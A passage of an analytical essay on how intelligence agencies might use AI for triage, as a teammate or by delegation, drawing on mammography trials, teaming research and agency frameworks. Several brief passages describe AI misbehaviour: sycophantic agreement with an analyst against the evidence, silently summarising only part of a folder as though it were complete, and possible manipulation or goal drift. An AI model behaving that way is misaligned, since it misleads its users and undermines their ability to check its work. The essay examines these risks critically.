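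Elusion can also make a poor filter look good when relevant items are rare. Suppose the port filter had 40% recall and the same 500 false alarms. It would discard 60 of the 100 relevant reports, but its elusion would be only 0.6%. An official who reads "less than 1% of discarded reports were relevant" could easily approve it. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* argues that an elusion sample alone is not enough for validation. It recommends that lawyers also sample the documents reviewers already marked as relevant or irrelevant, which gives a better estimate of recall.

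In *Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe*, a 2008 case quoted in Consilio's *Sampling Techniques for Litigation and Investigations* (2022), a federal court in Maryland put the burden of justifying a filtering method on the party that selects it. That party must be ready to explain its choice and to show that the method suits the task and that it carried the method out properly.

A dispute over a cooling fan worn around the neck shows what checking a document review can involve. Deal Genius had sued O2COOL for patent infringement, and the two companies were fighting over relevant emails. A January 2023 court order, which FindLaw reproduces in part, required Deal Genius to sample the emails that its keyword searches had not found and those that its own reviewers had marked as irrelevant. Deal Genius had to hand over anything relevant in the sample within ten days of its main production. It also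 had to disclose how many documents it had discarded and how many of those it had sampled.

That order places the duty on Deal Genius, not on a supplier or algorithm, which gives defenders of tools the clear ownership they want. But the order came about because an opponent had an interest in finding missing emails. An intelligence agency using a port filter faces no such opponent, so it may never produce the same numbers unless it assigns someone to demand them.

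### A filter also shapes the judgement

An audit can only find what the auditor recognises as relevant. Suppose the analysts who labelled the training reports were thinking about an attack, so they marked reports about ammunition and landing craft as relevant and reports about school places and rented flats as irrelevant. A filter trained on these labels discards every sign that soldiers' families are moving to the port, which is the best evidence for a change of garrison. An auditor with the same idea of relevance may read a report on school enrolment and count it as a correct discard.

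The filter shapes the analyst's judgement even though it never proposes an explanation. Recall doesn't measure this effect, because it counts every relevant report equally. Missing ten reports scattered across several topics might do no harm, but missing ten about the garrison could leave her with the wrong answer.

I think defenders of tools can answer part of this objection.

 

The agency can assign the audit to someone who favours another explanation or has not heard the leading one. It can label a second set of reports with the garrison in mind and compare what the two filters discard. It can also rank the reports without hiding any, so that if the question changes, a new search is enough. All three measures depend on somebody suspecting that the definition of relevance is too narrow, and the filter's measured error rate does not show whether it is.

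### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest field evidence for bounded triage comes from breast cancer screening, where the definition of a relevant finding is much more stable. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested an AI system that scores each mammogram for cancer risk. According to Lund University, the score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram, and the AI also marked suspicious findings for them.

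Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that, in earlier analyses, AI support reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29%. Those results did not show whether the system was also missing dangerous cancers, because a programme can miss some of these even while detecting more cancers overall.

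Interval cancers help answer that question. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it succeeded because the upper end of the interval is below 1.20.

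The study did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents it as a 12% reduction. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* gets the direction of the difference wrong in its headline, while its text correctly describes the numbers as comparable. Invasive interval cancers were also fewer with AI, 75 against 89, but Gommers and colleagues report that comparison only descriptively.

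The evidence that AI improves detection is firmer. Sensitivity, the medical name for recall, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). The improvement held across age groups and breast densities and for invasive cancers, but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening clears, was 98.5% in both groups, so AI improved detection without increasing false alarms.

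In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, counted the trial's size, random assignment and real-world setting among its strengths. According to AuntMinnie, it was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results as of early 2026. The AI both sorted the mammograms and marked suspicious areas, so the trial's results can't show how much each task contributed.

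In MASAI, the AI changed how much human attention each woman's images received, but at least one radiologist read every mammogram. That detail matters most for the port filter, because it means the trial is good evidence for triage but provides little evidence about filtering. An intelligence agency could copy the design by giving high-scoring reports to two analysts and the rest to one, but that would save far less time than leaving 9,410 reports unread.

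Misses are also easier to discover in screening than in analysis. A missed cancer is usually found eventually, and the Swedish researchers could count the misses two years later. If the port analyst misses the reports about the garrison and wrongly predicts an attack, she may learn that she was wrong when no attack comes. But she won't learn whether the filter caused the error unless someone checks the reports it discarded.

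### When the tool does not stay within its task

The mammography system had a defined task and could not start advising on treatment. An agency today may well use a general language model for its port filter, because the model can score reports without special training. On Monday the analyst asks it for scores. On Tuesday she asks why a customs notice scored 88, and the answer is useful, so on Wednesday she asks what the top fifty reports mean together. The model is now proposing an explanation, but the agency tested its recall on scoring reports, and that figure doesn't show how good the explanation is.

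Decision-support software as a whole has moved in the same direction. According to Cohen and colleagues, the systems of the 1970s to 1990s mostly collated and presented information, for tasks such as assigning military housing. In the 2000s designers turned to systems that recommended decisions, and newer ones can carry decisions out. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, likewise describe AI agents as evolving from passive tools into active collaborators. This history of what designers built does not establish how often an individual analyst lets a tool's task grow. But a chat window makes it easy, since she can add to the task by typing one more sentence. The CIA's planned assistants already combine triage with drafting.

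Omissions can also be harder to find in a general model's answer. Someone can sample the reports a classifier discards, but when a general model summarises fifty reports, whatever it left out is scattered through them. Michael Muller, an IBM researcher, points out in *Preserving Human Agency and Accountability in Human-AI Teaming* that people submit a job and receive a summarised result, with little view of the data at the stages in between, and "we don't know what may be missing".

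Defenders of tools can reply that an agency should limit how a model is used, whatever the model can do. The agency can give the analyst a screen that accepts reports and returns only scores, with no box for further questions. Etzioni's point about rewording suggests that the agency should also keep the wording of the instruction constant, and repeat the recall test whenever it does change the instruction or the supplier updates the model. It could check Shneiderman's activity logs to see whether people were using the model for anything else. With those restrictions, the agency can measure a general model's errors about as well as an ordinary classifier's. The lighter legal treatment that some narrow AI tasks receive makes more sense when it depends on such restrictions than when it depends on a product's label.

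Keeping a person in charge is hard to guarantee. Cohen and colleagues describe airport security agents who approve or veto the matches that face-recognition software proposes. The software is already more accurate than people in many circumstances, so a veto can make the result worse. People also show automation bias, accepting a machine's output instead of looking for evidence themselves. Cohen and colleagues cite the US personnel who failed to veto automated Patriot missile engagements that killed British and American pilots. As a contrasting example, they cite the airline pilots who relied as little as possible on their cockpit aids and landed safely on the Hudson River after geese had disabled both engines. Human authority is most valuable in situations the designers did not foresee, provided the person has the time and skill to use it.

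The port analyst has more time than a missile crew, and reading 590 reports keeps her familiar with the evidence. But the restrictions that make her filter measurable also limit its usefulness. If the model may only return scores, it cannot suggest that the soldiers are a new garrison, even when the reports it has just scored support that explanation.

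## The case for AI as a teammate in sustained analysis

If a model may only return scores, the analyst has to explain the port by herself. Supporters of AI teammates think this restriction denies her help with the hardest part of her job, which is building an explanation and revising it as evidence arrives. They also doubt that she could delegate this work through separate requests, since the answer to each one depends on the others.

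### Why the question does not divide neatly

Suppose she asks the AI, in three separate sessions, what the fuel is for, why the ferry service stopped and which unit the soldiers belong to. She gets three sound answers. The quantity of fuel would suit an exercise or an attack, the ferry company gave no reason for the cancellation, and the soldiers come from a brigade based inland. None of this explains what is happening at the port. But if the brigade is replacing the garrison, the army may have hired the ferries to move the soldiers' households, and some of the fuel may be for the ferries. To see this, she has to let a guess about the soldiers change what she asks about the fuel and the ferries.

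*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) sets out a theory of work like this. It extends the psychologist Herbert Clark's account of conversation to relay races, driving in traffic and football coaching. In a joint activity, the parties intend to work together, and what each one does depends on what the other does. Two researchers who each write half a paper and join the halves at the end are working in parallel, not jointly. The analyst and the AI were also working in parallel when she asked her three questions.

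Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, treat interdependence as the one feature common to all teamwork. They borrow three types of it from the organisation theorist James Thompson. Analysts who label old reports for a classifier have pooled interdependence, because each works alone and their labels are then combined. The port filter and its user have sequential interdependence, like two stations on an assembly line. Explaining the port involves reciprocal interdependence, because the analyst and the AI each start from the other's latest contribution.

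Johnson and Vera compare this to playing a piece of music as a duet. The notes may be the same as in a solo, but the players must also stay together. Johnson and Vera call the ability to do this "teaming intelligence" and argue that AI needs more of it as it becomes more capable. As evidence, they point out that pilots usually need longer training for more advanced airliners, and that investments in autonomy have raised the US Department of Defense's operating costs. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues had already made interdependence central to designing robots that work more like teammates. In a letter to the magazine that published Johnson and Vera's article, *The Case for Teamwork* (2019), other researchers wrote that they and many others had been making this case for three decades.

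One of Johnson and Vera's examples is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. The original bumped around a room at random. A later model mapped the room, which let its owner see where it had cleaned and schedule its work. Johnson and Vera think this is typical of AI: engineers aim for full automation and end up designing for collaboration. But Shneiderman would also want a good tool to have a map and a schedule. The Roomba is evidence that people need to see and control what a machine does, which is a weaker claim than saying the machine should share their reasoning.

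*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report on military uses of AI, accepts AI systems as team members on much the same terms as Cooke does. It predicted that AI would remain inadequate on its own in many complex and novel situations for the foreseeable future. AI has improved a great deal since then, so this is now a weaker reason for teaming. A more durable reason is that the analyst knows things the AI does not, such as what worried the minister at their last meeting, while the AI can compare thousands of reports that the analyst has no time to read.

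### What partners have to do for each other

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) turned the theory into requirements for machines. It began with four things people need for joint work: an agreement to work together, common ground, the ability to predict each other, and the ability to redirect each other.

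They call the agreement the Basic Compact. It is usually tacit, and it commits each party to put the joint work ahead of some of its own short-term goals, to help repair misunderstandings, and to tell the others before dropping out. Klein and Feltovich's example is a convoy of two cars. Bob does not know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice. She has to drive more slowly than usual and avoid clever shortcuts, and neither may leave the convoy without signaling. If Bob takes a wrong turn, Alice may conclude that he now knows the way and drive off.

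At the port, the AI might reach its text limit after reading 400 of the 600 reports in a folder. If it summarises those 400 as though they were the whole folder, it has dropped part of the shared work without telling the analyst. She could easily give it the other 200 in a second batch, but only if she knows that it stopped.

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and need for the work. Klein and colleagues describe a senior anaesthetist who returned to an operation, saw on the monitors that the patient's heart was beating fast, and remarked on it in three words. He understood from the resident's short reply that a slow heartbeat would have been worse. They could then work out together why the heart had slowed earlier. They understood each other because of their training, what had already happened in the operation, and what the monitors showed. These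 correspond to the theory's three sources of common ground.

On Wednesday, the port analyst types "look at the families again". A search assistant would return every report that mentions a family. An AI that has worked with her since Monday and kept a record can infer that she wants to reopen the garrison explanation, starting with school places and rented flats. The analyst and the AI don't need identical knowledge. Klein and colleagues expect people with different perspectives to sometimes do better, because they have to reconcile what each understands.

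Each partner also has to predict what the other will do in order to plan its own work. If the AI always reports landing craft as soon as it finds them, the analyst can infer from an afternoon without reports that it has found none. She may be wrong if the AI has changed its routine without telling her.

*Ten Challenges* concedes that a system that adapts to its user becomes harder to predict, which may make the user reluctant to adapt to it. Airline pilots using flight-management systems often wondered what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. People can predict a colleague by imagining what they would do in the same position, but this seldom works with a machine. Designers therefore have to display the machine's status and plans. For the port analyst, the display could list what the AI has read, what it is reading now and which explanation it will test next.

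*How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) calls this property observability and pairs it with directability, which lets users change what the machine is doing when they see a need. The analyst should be able to redirect the AI mid-search from the attack explanation to the garrison without losing Monday's work. She can also set standing limits, such as requiring it to ask before it queries a partner agency's database, and tighten them if it performs badly.

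In Johnson and Vera's view, the analyst and the AI direct each other, and direction includes warnings, suggestions and well-chosen facts. If the AI mentions that the soldiers' families have signed two-year leases, the analyst will probably spend the afternoon differently, even though it gave her no instruction. Unlike a filter, the AI can help her in this way, but it can also lead her to waste an afternoon on a lease it misread.

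### Repairing a misunderstanding

Klein and colleagues think partners inevitably lose common ground, so partners have to keep looking for signs that they have lost it. They give an example of what they call the fundamental common ground breakdown. Gary had arranged for his colleague Dave to give one of Gary's talks in Vienna, and he asked an assistant to send Dave "the presentation". She sent the slides but not a separate file of handouts for an exercise. Dave did not know the handouts existed, so he did not ask for them, and Gary assumed he had everything. They discovered the mistake the day before Dave left, when Gary happened to stop by.

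Something similar could happen at the port, with worse results. On Tuesday, a colleague tells the analyst that the navy has issued a public warning to shipping, which is a sign of an exercise. She assumes the notice is in the folder she shares with the AI, but it isn't. The AI does not ask for it because nothing in the folder suggests it exists. When the AI's next draft plays down the possibility of an exercise, she thinks it has judged the warning to be a cover story, and she starts looking for evidence of deception. Each further paragraph seems to confirm that the AI has information she lacks.

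Clark's "joint action ladder" helps explain her mistake. The receiver of a message has to attend to it, perceive its contents, understand them and act on them. If the receiver acts sensibly on the message, the sender can usually infer that he understood it. It is risky to infer understanding from delivery alone, because the receiver may not read the message or may take it to mean something else. Even if the notice had been in the folder, the analyst could not have assumed that the AI had taken it into account.

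One remedy is for the AI to report what it has received and how it understands it. Klein and colleagues doubt that this generally works between people, since Gary's assistant was sure she knew what "the presentation" meant and had no reason to describe it. They think Gary would have done better to explain that he wanted Dave to run the same session in Vienna. Likewise, if the analyst tells the AI that she must decide whether to warn the minister this week, it can reply that a notice to shipping would matter a great deal and that it has none on file. An AI can also easily report its understanding even when nothing seems wrong, so reporting may work better with software than with a busy colleague.

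How the analyst words her questions also matters. In a flight simulation with a leaking fuel tank, the captain asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no because he could keep the aircraft level, although it was handling badly. The crew took another ten minutes to confirm the leak. If the analyst asks whether the exercise explanation has any problems, she may get an equally honest and unhelpful answer. She will learn more by asking which reports the explanation doesn't account for.

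This coordination takes time. Partners wait for each other, hand over work, waste effort when one of them changes direction, and have to work out which of them caused a problem. Klein and colleagues point out that a relay team that put 24 runners around a 400-metre track would have fresher runners, but would lose more time in the handoffs than it gained. For the same reason, the analyst gains little from a partnership when she only needs 10,000 reports scored. The coordination is easier to justify when she has a week and the explanation keeps changing.

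### Two designs for intelligence work

The machine analytic assistant, a 2019 design for intelligence analysis, is a software agent that manages other programs for the analyst. It chooses programs that can search text or recognise objects in images, runs them in a suitable order and combines the results. It learns new routines by watching the analyst or training with her, and it suggests further searches based on her goals and past work. Ideally, it also uses policies to decide when it needs her approval, so that it interrupts her about costly or risky steps but not routine ones.

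The designers wanted the assistant to offer, defend and challenge explanations, but they expected it to manage only rudimentary analysis. They thought legal rules and the consequences of failure would keep it from doing more for the foreseeable future. The CIA's AI-generated report suggests that at least one agency has since become willing to let AI do more.

The designers also used a framework by Salas and colleagues, who had reviewed two decades of research on human teams, to ask which parts of human teamwork apply to software. Shared mental models apply well, and so does monitoring each other's performance, since analyst and assistant can catch each other's errors. Taking over work from an overloaded teammate applies poorly, because the two do different jobs and have different limits. Mutual trust does not apply either. People need it partly because a colleague may put his own interests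 first, and the designers assumed that software has no interests.

They concluded that researchers should first identify the functions joint work requires and then find the best way to perform each one, whether or not it resembles human conversation. For example, a shared timeline that highlights contradictory dates might maintain common ground at the port better than a chatty message. This reasoning still supports joint work, but not the assumption that a more humanlike partner is better.

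*Teaming up with information agents* (van Diggelen, Jorritsma and van der Vecht, 2021) describes a tool built at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, to compare ways of dividing work between a user and AI agents. The user gets a scenario, such as an unknown drone near a military site, and several hypotheses, including preparation for an attack, espionage and a false alarm. The aim is to find the most likely hypothesis by collecting and processing information from various sources. In manual mode, the user does all the work. In autonomous mode, simulated AI agents do it all, and in collaborative mode, the user and the agents work together.

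Van Diggelen and his co-authors found the manual mode slow and tedious, but they saw three drawbacks in the autonomous mode. The analyst could not correct the agents' mistakes, control which sensitive sources they opened, or use her experience to point them in a promising direction. An agency could deal with the first two by reviewing the results afterwards and limiting the sources in advance. The third is a better argument for a teammate, because the analyst may not know which direction is promising until she sees what the agents have found.

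The TNO team also warned that a person cannot switch instantly between doing the work and leaving it to the agents, so the design needs a handover period. Even a highly autonomous system takes up some of the person's attention, because they have to be ready to step back in. The team had not yet tested which arrangement works best, so the tool supports the case for AI as a teammate as a demonstration, but doesn't provide evidence that it improves judgements.

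### Training a model to reason with someone

Current chat models can propose hypotheses and dispute the analyst's. Jain (2025), in *Collaborative Causal Sensemaking*, argues that any real joint reasoning is incidental, because developers train models as "answer engines". Some training methods reward answers that people prefer, and others reward answers that a program can verify. Neither rewards a model for tracking how a partner's understanding changes over a week. Rewarding approval can also produce sycophancy, in which a model agrees with its user against the evidence. If the port analyst favours the exercise explanation, a sycophantic model will keep giving her reasons to believe it.

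Jain proposes training AI to work with a particular expert to build, criticise and revise an account of causes and goals. His example is a physics teacher whose student draws correct diagrams but misapplies Newton's third law when explaining it. A standard assistant prescribes a worksheet, whereas the proposed one asks whether the student is confused about the vocabulary. The teacher and the AI then test that idea, revise their explanation of the student's mistake, and change the lesson.

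Jain sketches a training objective for this:

J ≈ E[Σ γᵗrₜ] − λ_W E[d_W] − λ_G E[d_G]

The first term is the expected reward for doing the task well, added up over time, with γ giving less weight to later rewards. d_W measures how far the AI's account of the causes differs from the person's, and d_G measures how far their goals differ. The two λ values set the penalty for each kind of difference. If the analyst thinks the soldiers are on exercise and the AI identifies them as a new garrison, d_W is above zero. If she wants to know whether to warn the minister tonight and the AI is working towards a complete history of the port, d_G is above zero.

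Taken literally, the formula gives the AI a reason to adopt the analyst's mistakes. Jain says he does not intend this. He wants the AI to keep its own hypotheses and contest hers when the evidence is strongly against them. He also suggests rewarding disagreements that lead to a test neither partner would have run alone. But a trainer cannot observe what is in the analyst's head, so d_W would have to be estimated from substitutes, such as how well she and the AI predict each other's answers to what-if questions. A poor substitute could still reward the AI for agreeing with her.

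Jain would train such models in simulated worlds where each partner sees only part of the evidence, so they have to share what they see to succeed. The AI would also have to learn when an objection is worth the interruption. Jain acknowledges that an AI trained to resist sycophancy could become overconfident or manipulative, and that one that infers goals for itself could drift from what people want. The proposal is a research agenda, and its central hypothesis, that aligned partners would spend less time checking each other, is untested.

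### A plan for intelligence agencies

*Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025) describes how an agency might move in three phases from using AI as a tool to working with it as a partner. Grunspan is a retired CIA officer, and her co-authors work on digital and AI strategy at the CIA, but they write in a personal capacity. In the first phase, AI automates repetitive work and processes data, while officers oversee it and verify its output. In the second, AI becomes a collaborator that combines different kinds of sources, while officers guide the development of hypotheses, decide what to focus on and evaluate what the AI produces. In the third, AI becomes a "strategic partner" that monitors world events and helps to plan influence operations, while people concentrate on oversight, ethics, leadership and final decisions.

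The second phase closely matches the joint work on the port question. The third goes further, because the AI would autonomously find and exploit opportunities to influence adversaries. An officer who worked on hypotheses in the second phase would mostly supervise in the third, which is closer to delegation. The argument that analysis requires shared reasoning therefore supports the second phase much better than the third. Grunspan and colleagues say their ideas depend heavily on substantial advances in AI, and they set no test that an agency must pass before moving from one phase to the next.

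### What the analyst still does

An analyst with an AI teammate still has a demanding job. She works on the explanation herself, challenges the AI's contributions and expects it to challenge hers, and makes the final judgement. Abigail Sellen and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft describe a similar division of work in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*. The AI works under human direction and can monitor the situation or take over tasks when needed, while the person, as pilot, keeps ultimate control and responsibility.

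Sellen and Horvitz base much of their case on the problems of automation in aviation. People are poor at monitoring, and in a classic study even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Pilots who leave the flying to an autopilot can also lose the skills and awareness they need to take over. An analyst who only approves finished drafts faces the same risks, while one who works on the explanation with the AI stays in practice. Staying in practice doesn't guarantee that she can still spot errors in reasoning she has shared, or that the pair will reach better judgements than either would alone.

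Aviation also shows why the analyst and the AI need to challenge each other. Junior crew members' reluctance to challenge their captain contributed to the deadliest accident in aviation history, the 1977 collision of two airliners at Tenerife. An AI that always accepts the analyst's framing would repeat that mistake. Sellen and Horvitz also suggest that it sometimes makes more sense for the AI to monitor the person, as a spelling checker does. At the port, the analyst could write the judgement while the AI looks for reports that contradict it.

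### A partner need not be an equal

Critics object that an AI cannot be held to account and has no stable goals, so it lacks what people rely on in a colleague. Supporters reply that a teammate doesn't have to be an equal, and they often point to working dogs. In a search for survivors, the handler chooses the area and the dog follows a scent she cannot smell. Each needs the other, but nobody holds the dog responsible for the search. Cooke and her co-authors add that designing a machine as a teammate can make it more human-centred, because designers can draw on decades of research on how teams form, train and work.

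*Ten Challenges* makes a similarly modest prediction that agents might one day be team members in the way a young child or a novice can be, with a limited version of the Basic Compact. In 2019, Johnson and Vera rated dogs as much more capable teammates than the most sophisticated technology then in use. They said small children can ask questions, take instruction, and give and receive explanations, abilities they considered uncommon in AI. Language models can now do all of these to some degree, so the comparison probably underrates them as conversational partners.

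The comparison works well for accountability as long as people remember who the handler is, which may be harder with a machine that talks. In the discussion that McCarthy started, Miller said that he blames himself when he hits his thumb with a hammer, but would be more likely to blame a computer or robot that did something harmful.

The comparison with a dog and its handler is weaker when it comes to stable goals. A handler may work with the same dog for years and learn what it wants and how it behaves when it is unsure. A language model's supplier can replace it overnight, and a sycophantic model may change its position because the analyst has changed hers. An agency can keep the same version of the model for a whole project and record the agreed goal in a file, but the analyst still won't have the years of experience that a handler has with one dog.

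A dog also has a narrow job, and its handler can often test its signal by digging where it barks. But if the AI tells the analyst that the soldiers are a new garrison, she can't test that claim with a single check.

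## The case for dropping both labels

Shneiderman's supertool and Sellen and Horvitz's co-pilot could be the same software, since each does a lot of work by itself and leaves the person in control. Some researchers and designers therefore want to stop arguing about what to call AI and instead decide, for each task, who does the work, how much of it the AI does unprompted, and who can overrule whom.

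*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams, treats the allocation of work, the degree of automation and human control as separate choices. It notes that a critic may find a problem without having the authority to stop the work. An agency could give an AI this role at the port. If the AI notices that the analyst's draft ignores the families' two-year leases, the agency could hold the draft until she answers, send it to the reviewers with a warning, or let it go ahead unchanged. The agency has to make this choice whether it calls the AI a tool or a teammate.

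The labels don't fit everyday use well either. According to *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), discussions of AI in knowledge work mostly treat it as a practical tool, which suits the expectation that professionals stay in control. But people also interact socially with chat systems, and researchers still lack good terms for these interactions.

### The sidekick

In *Beyond the Tool vs. Teammate Debate*, Bruni, Freiman and Riddle (2023) call the debate "quite sterile". They design systems for defence and other high-pressure work, and neither label gave them enough guidance on what to build. They propose the sidekick instead, a helper like Batman's butler Alfred, who does some of the work himself and makes the rest easier for Batman. A software sidekick should learn its user's preferences, anticipate her needs and remain discreet.

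The team reviewed more than a dozen projects, voted on the design principles the projects had in common, and settled on six. A sidekick should do any step that doesn't need human thought, fit the user's way of working, and be open about its knowledge and the limits of its competence. It should also learn from use, put simplicity before cleverness, and match what it shows to the user's skill with data. The user can turn off the automated help.

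Their first sidekick, ALFRED, was for US Army intelligence analysts who did not have time to go through all their sources. It searches hundreds of thousands of documents in the background, then picks out, ranks and summarises the important information. Its recommendations depend on where the analyst is in her work and what she will need later. At the port, it might show her ship arrivals on Monday and have reports about housing ready for Thursday, when she starts comparing explanations. It treats everything she does as feedback, whether she rates a document or stars it for later.

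ALFRED has more initiative than a search assistant, but it doesn't argue with the analyst about what the evidence means. The sidekick idea helps here because it lets a designer combine features that the "tool" and "teammate" labels would separate. The paper doesn't report whether analysts reached better judgements with ALFRED, though, and Bruni and Riddle's employer, Aptima, owns the "Sidekick" trademark.

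By learning the analyst's preferences, ALFRED could also narrow what she sees, much as one-sided training labels narrow a filter. If she stars reports about ammunition on Monday, it may rank reports about school enrolments lower for the rest of the week. Bruni and colleagues recognise that such software can cause complacency and errors of omission. Their principle on trust calls for transparency but doesn't specifically require the software to show her what it has stopped recommending, and a discreet sidekick may not interrupt her to point this out.

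### Starting from the analyst's work

Dstl, the UK defence ministry's science laboratory, based its guide *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023) on watching intelligence experts use old systems and new AI, and on interviews with people at all levels. The guide uses "human-machine teaming" only to mean getting people to work well with technology. Dstl expects the relationship between people and technology to keep changing.

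The guide distinguishes puzzles from mysteries. A puzzle, such as which ships are in the port, has a definite answer that more information can supply. A mystery depends on human behaviour, and an analyst may never be sure of the answer. Why the ships came is closer to a mystery, at least until the other government acts. Dstl found it easier to design AI for structured methods than for an experienced analyst's intuition, which is a reason to give AI different roles in the two kinds of problem.

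Before introducing a system, an agency should ask what it wants to find out, who has a stake in the answer and how the data were produced. Dstl gives the example of crime records, which may omit a crime that a police officer prevented with a quiet word. Shipping data have a similar gap if some captains switch off their tracking equipment.

The agency should then map its existing systems and the analysts' tasks, including the cues and expectations behind their judgements. At the port, this might show that the analyst relies heavily on noticing what is missing, such as field hospitals. If the agency gives the search for them to an AI, the AI has to report which sources it checked, because otherwise she can't tell whether the hospitals are absent or the AI didn't look.

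Dstl also wants analysts to help choose the measures of success. It suggests a short questionnaire on workload before analysts start using the AI and at intervals afterwards, along with trials in real working conditions. It found controlled experiments less helpful than it had hoped, because analysts rarely learn what would have happened if they had decided differently, and few are free to take part.

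The guide therefore accepts users' own accounts of how well a system works, which can reveal problems that a speed test would miss. Analysts compared working with some AI systems to "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius", and Dstl warns that working out how AI reached an answer uses up some of the time it saves. But users are poor judges of whether their decisions have improved, as the fluency trap shows. An agency could test the puzzle parts of the work against known answers and rely on interviews only where none exist.

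### Delegation as a separate arrangement

Besides a goal and limits, delegation needs an acceptance test, a list of conditions that the finished work must meet. The test is needed because the person is absent while the AI works. She doesn't do the reasoning between bounded tasks, as she would with a tool, or see the AI drop an explanation in time to object, as she could with a teammate.

For the port, the goal might be to say whether the activity signals an attack, an exercise or a change of garrison. The limits might be that the AI uses only the 10,000 reports, does not contact a partner agency, and finishes by noon on Thursday. The acceptance test might require a source for every factual claim and the best evidence against the conclusion. The analyst might also check 30 citations at random and reject the draft if any is wrong. If all 30 are right, she can be 95% confident that fewer than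 about 10% of the draft's citations are wrong. A draft that passes this test could still wrongly predict an attack.

Martin describes how decision-makers delegate sensing (collecting information) and sense-making to an intelligence service. A port filter takes over part of the sensing, while an AI that drafts the judgement takes over sense-making as well. If the analyst passes the minister's question on to an AI, the minister is relying on a second delegation that he may know nothing about.

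*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, argues that delegating work to an agent "is not tool use" because it affects quality, accountability and risk. It recommends that teams keep a registry of what they have delegated, how much autonomy the AI has, why they chose that level, and how well the AI has performed. It also says teams should be able to give a task back to a person without stigma, because organisations under pressure tend to delegate more and more.

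A registry would help with delegation that nobody planned. Small Wars Journal (2026) uses the term "epistemic delegation" for military reliance on commercial platforms that influence what appears on a screen before anyone makes a decision. These platforms combine drone feeds, satellite images and ground reports, and rank threats by urgency. The term stretches the word "delegation", since an officer can use such a display and still do the reasoning. But the port filter also determines what the analyst sees, so the agency should include it in the registry too.

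### Deciding what to hand over

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, offers a more systematic way to choose. It draws on contingency theory, which holds that no single way of organising work is best in all circumstances. The paper lists 11 task characteristics that affect how to delegate. Three matter most for the port: how easily someone can verify the result, whether anyone can undo it, and how serious a failure would be.

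A person can delegate a mathematical proof to a system she doesn't trust if a program can check every step. Open-ended research is much harder to verify, so it requires either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight. Tomašev and colleagues also want stricter controls on actions that nobody can reverse, such as sending an email, than on those that can be undone, such as drafting one.

The port question contains tasks of several kinds:

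| Task | How easily she can verify it | Harm from an unnoticed error | Can she undo it? | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a customs notice | Easily, with a second translator | Usually small | Yes | Tool |
| Build a timeline of ship arrivals | Fairly easily, by sampling the records | Moderate | Yes | Delegation |
| Explain why the soldiers came | With difficulty | Large | Yes, until the judgement goes out | Joint problem-solving |
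| Ask a partner agency for its reports | Easily, but only after sending the request | Large if it reveals a secret interest | No | AI drafts, analyst approves |
| Warn the minister | With difficulty | Very large | Hardly, once he has acted | Analyst and reviewers |

Some of these choices would also change depending on how much background the task needs and how subjective it is. The AI could build the timeline from the shipping records alone, but it may need years of knowledge about the region to explain the soldiers' arrival. If the minister wants a "short" paper, the analyst may have to see two versions before she knows what he would consider short, so she is better off working through drafts with the AI.

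*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* summarises work by Lubars and Tan, who explain people's willingness to delegate by motivation as well as by difficulty, risk and trust. The port analyst might keep the timeline for herself, even though it's easy to delegate, because she learns the port's normal traffic by building it.

Checking takes time, which limits how much one person can delegate. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to a manager's span of control, the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. Agencies need to find out how many AI agents an expert can oversee without tiring or missing too many errors. If the analyst needs three hours to check a draft properly, she can't check five a day. *HAIF* would have the agency plan for checking time and record how often reviewers accept faulty work. Tomašev and colleagues think monitoring could cost so much for some important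 tasks that delegating to a person would be cheaper.

A finished draft also leaves out much of what a checker would want to see. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that the document usually doesn't come with a record of the hypotheses an analyst considered or the source biases she weighed. It proposes a searchable log of the whole analysis, which AI could help keep. Such a log would let the port analyst see that the AI opened 40 reports about ammunition and only two about housing. That record is better evidence than the AI's own account of why it rejected the garrison explanation.

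### What the words do to people

If the labels had no effect on people, an agency could use either one and concentrate on the tasks. *What's in a Name*, published in the journal Human Factors in June 2026, tested how calling AI a "teammate", a "support" or a "tool" affects people's perceptions of its agency (how far it can plan and act towards goals) and its conscious experience, such as feelings.

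The first of its three studies surveyed 751 American employees who used AI at work at least once a week. Those who saw their AI as a teammate tended to attribute more agency and experience to it. Because the employees had chosen how to see it themselves, the survey can't show whether the word "teammate" would have changed how much agency or experience they attributed to it.

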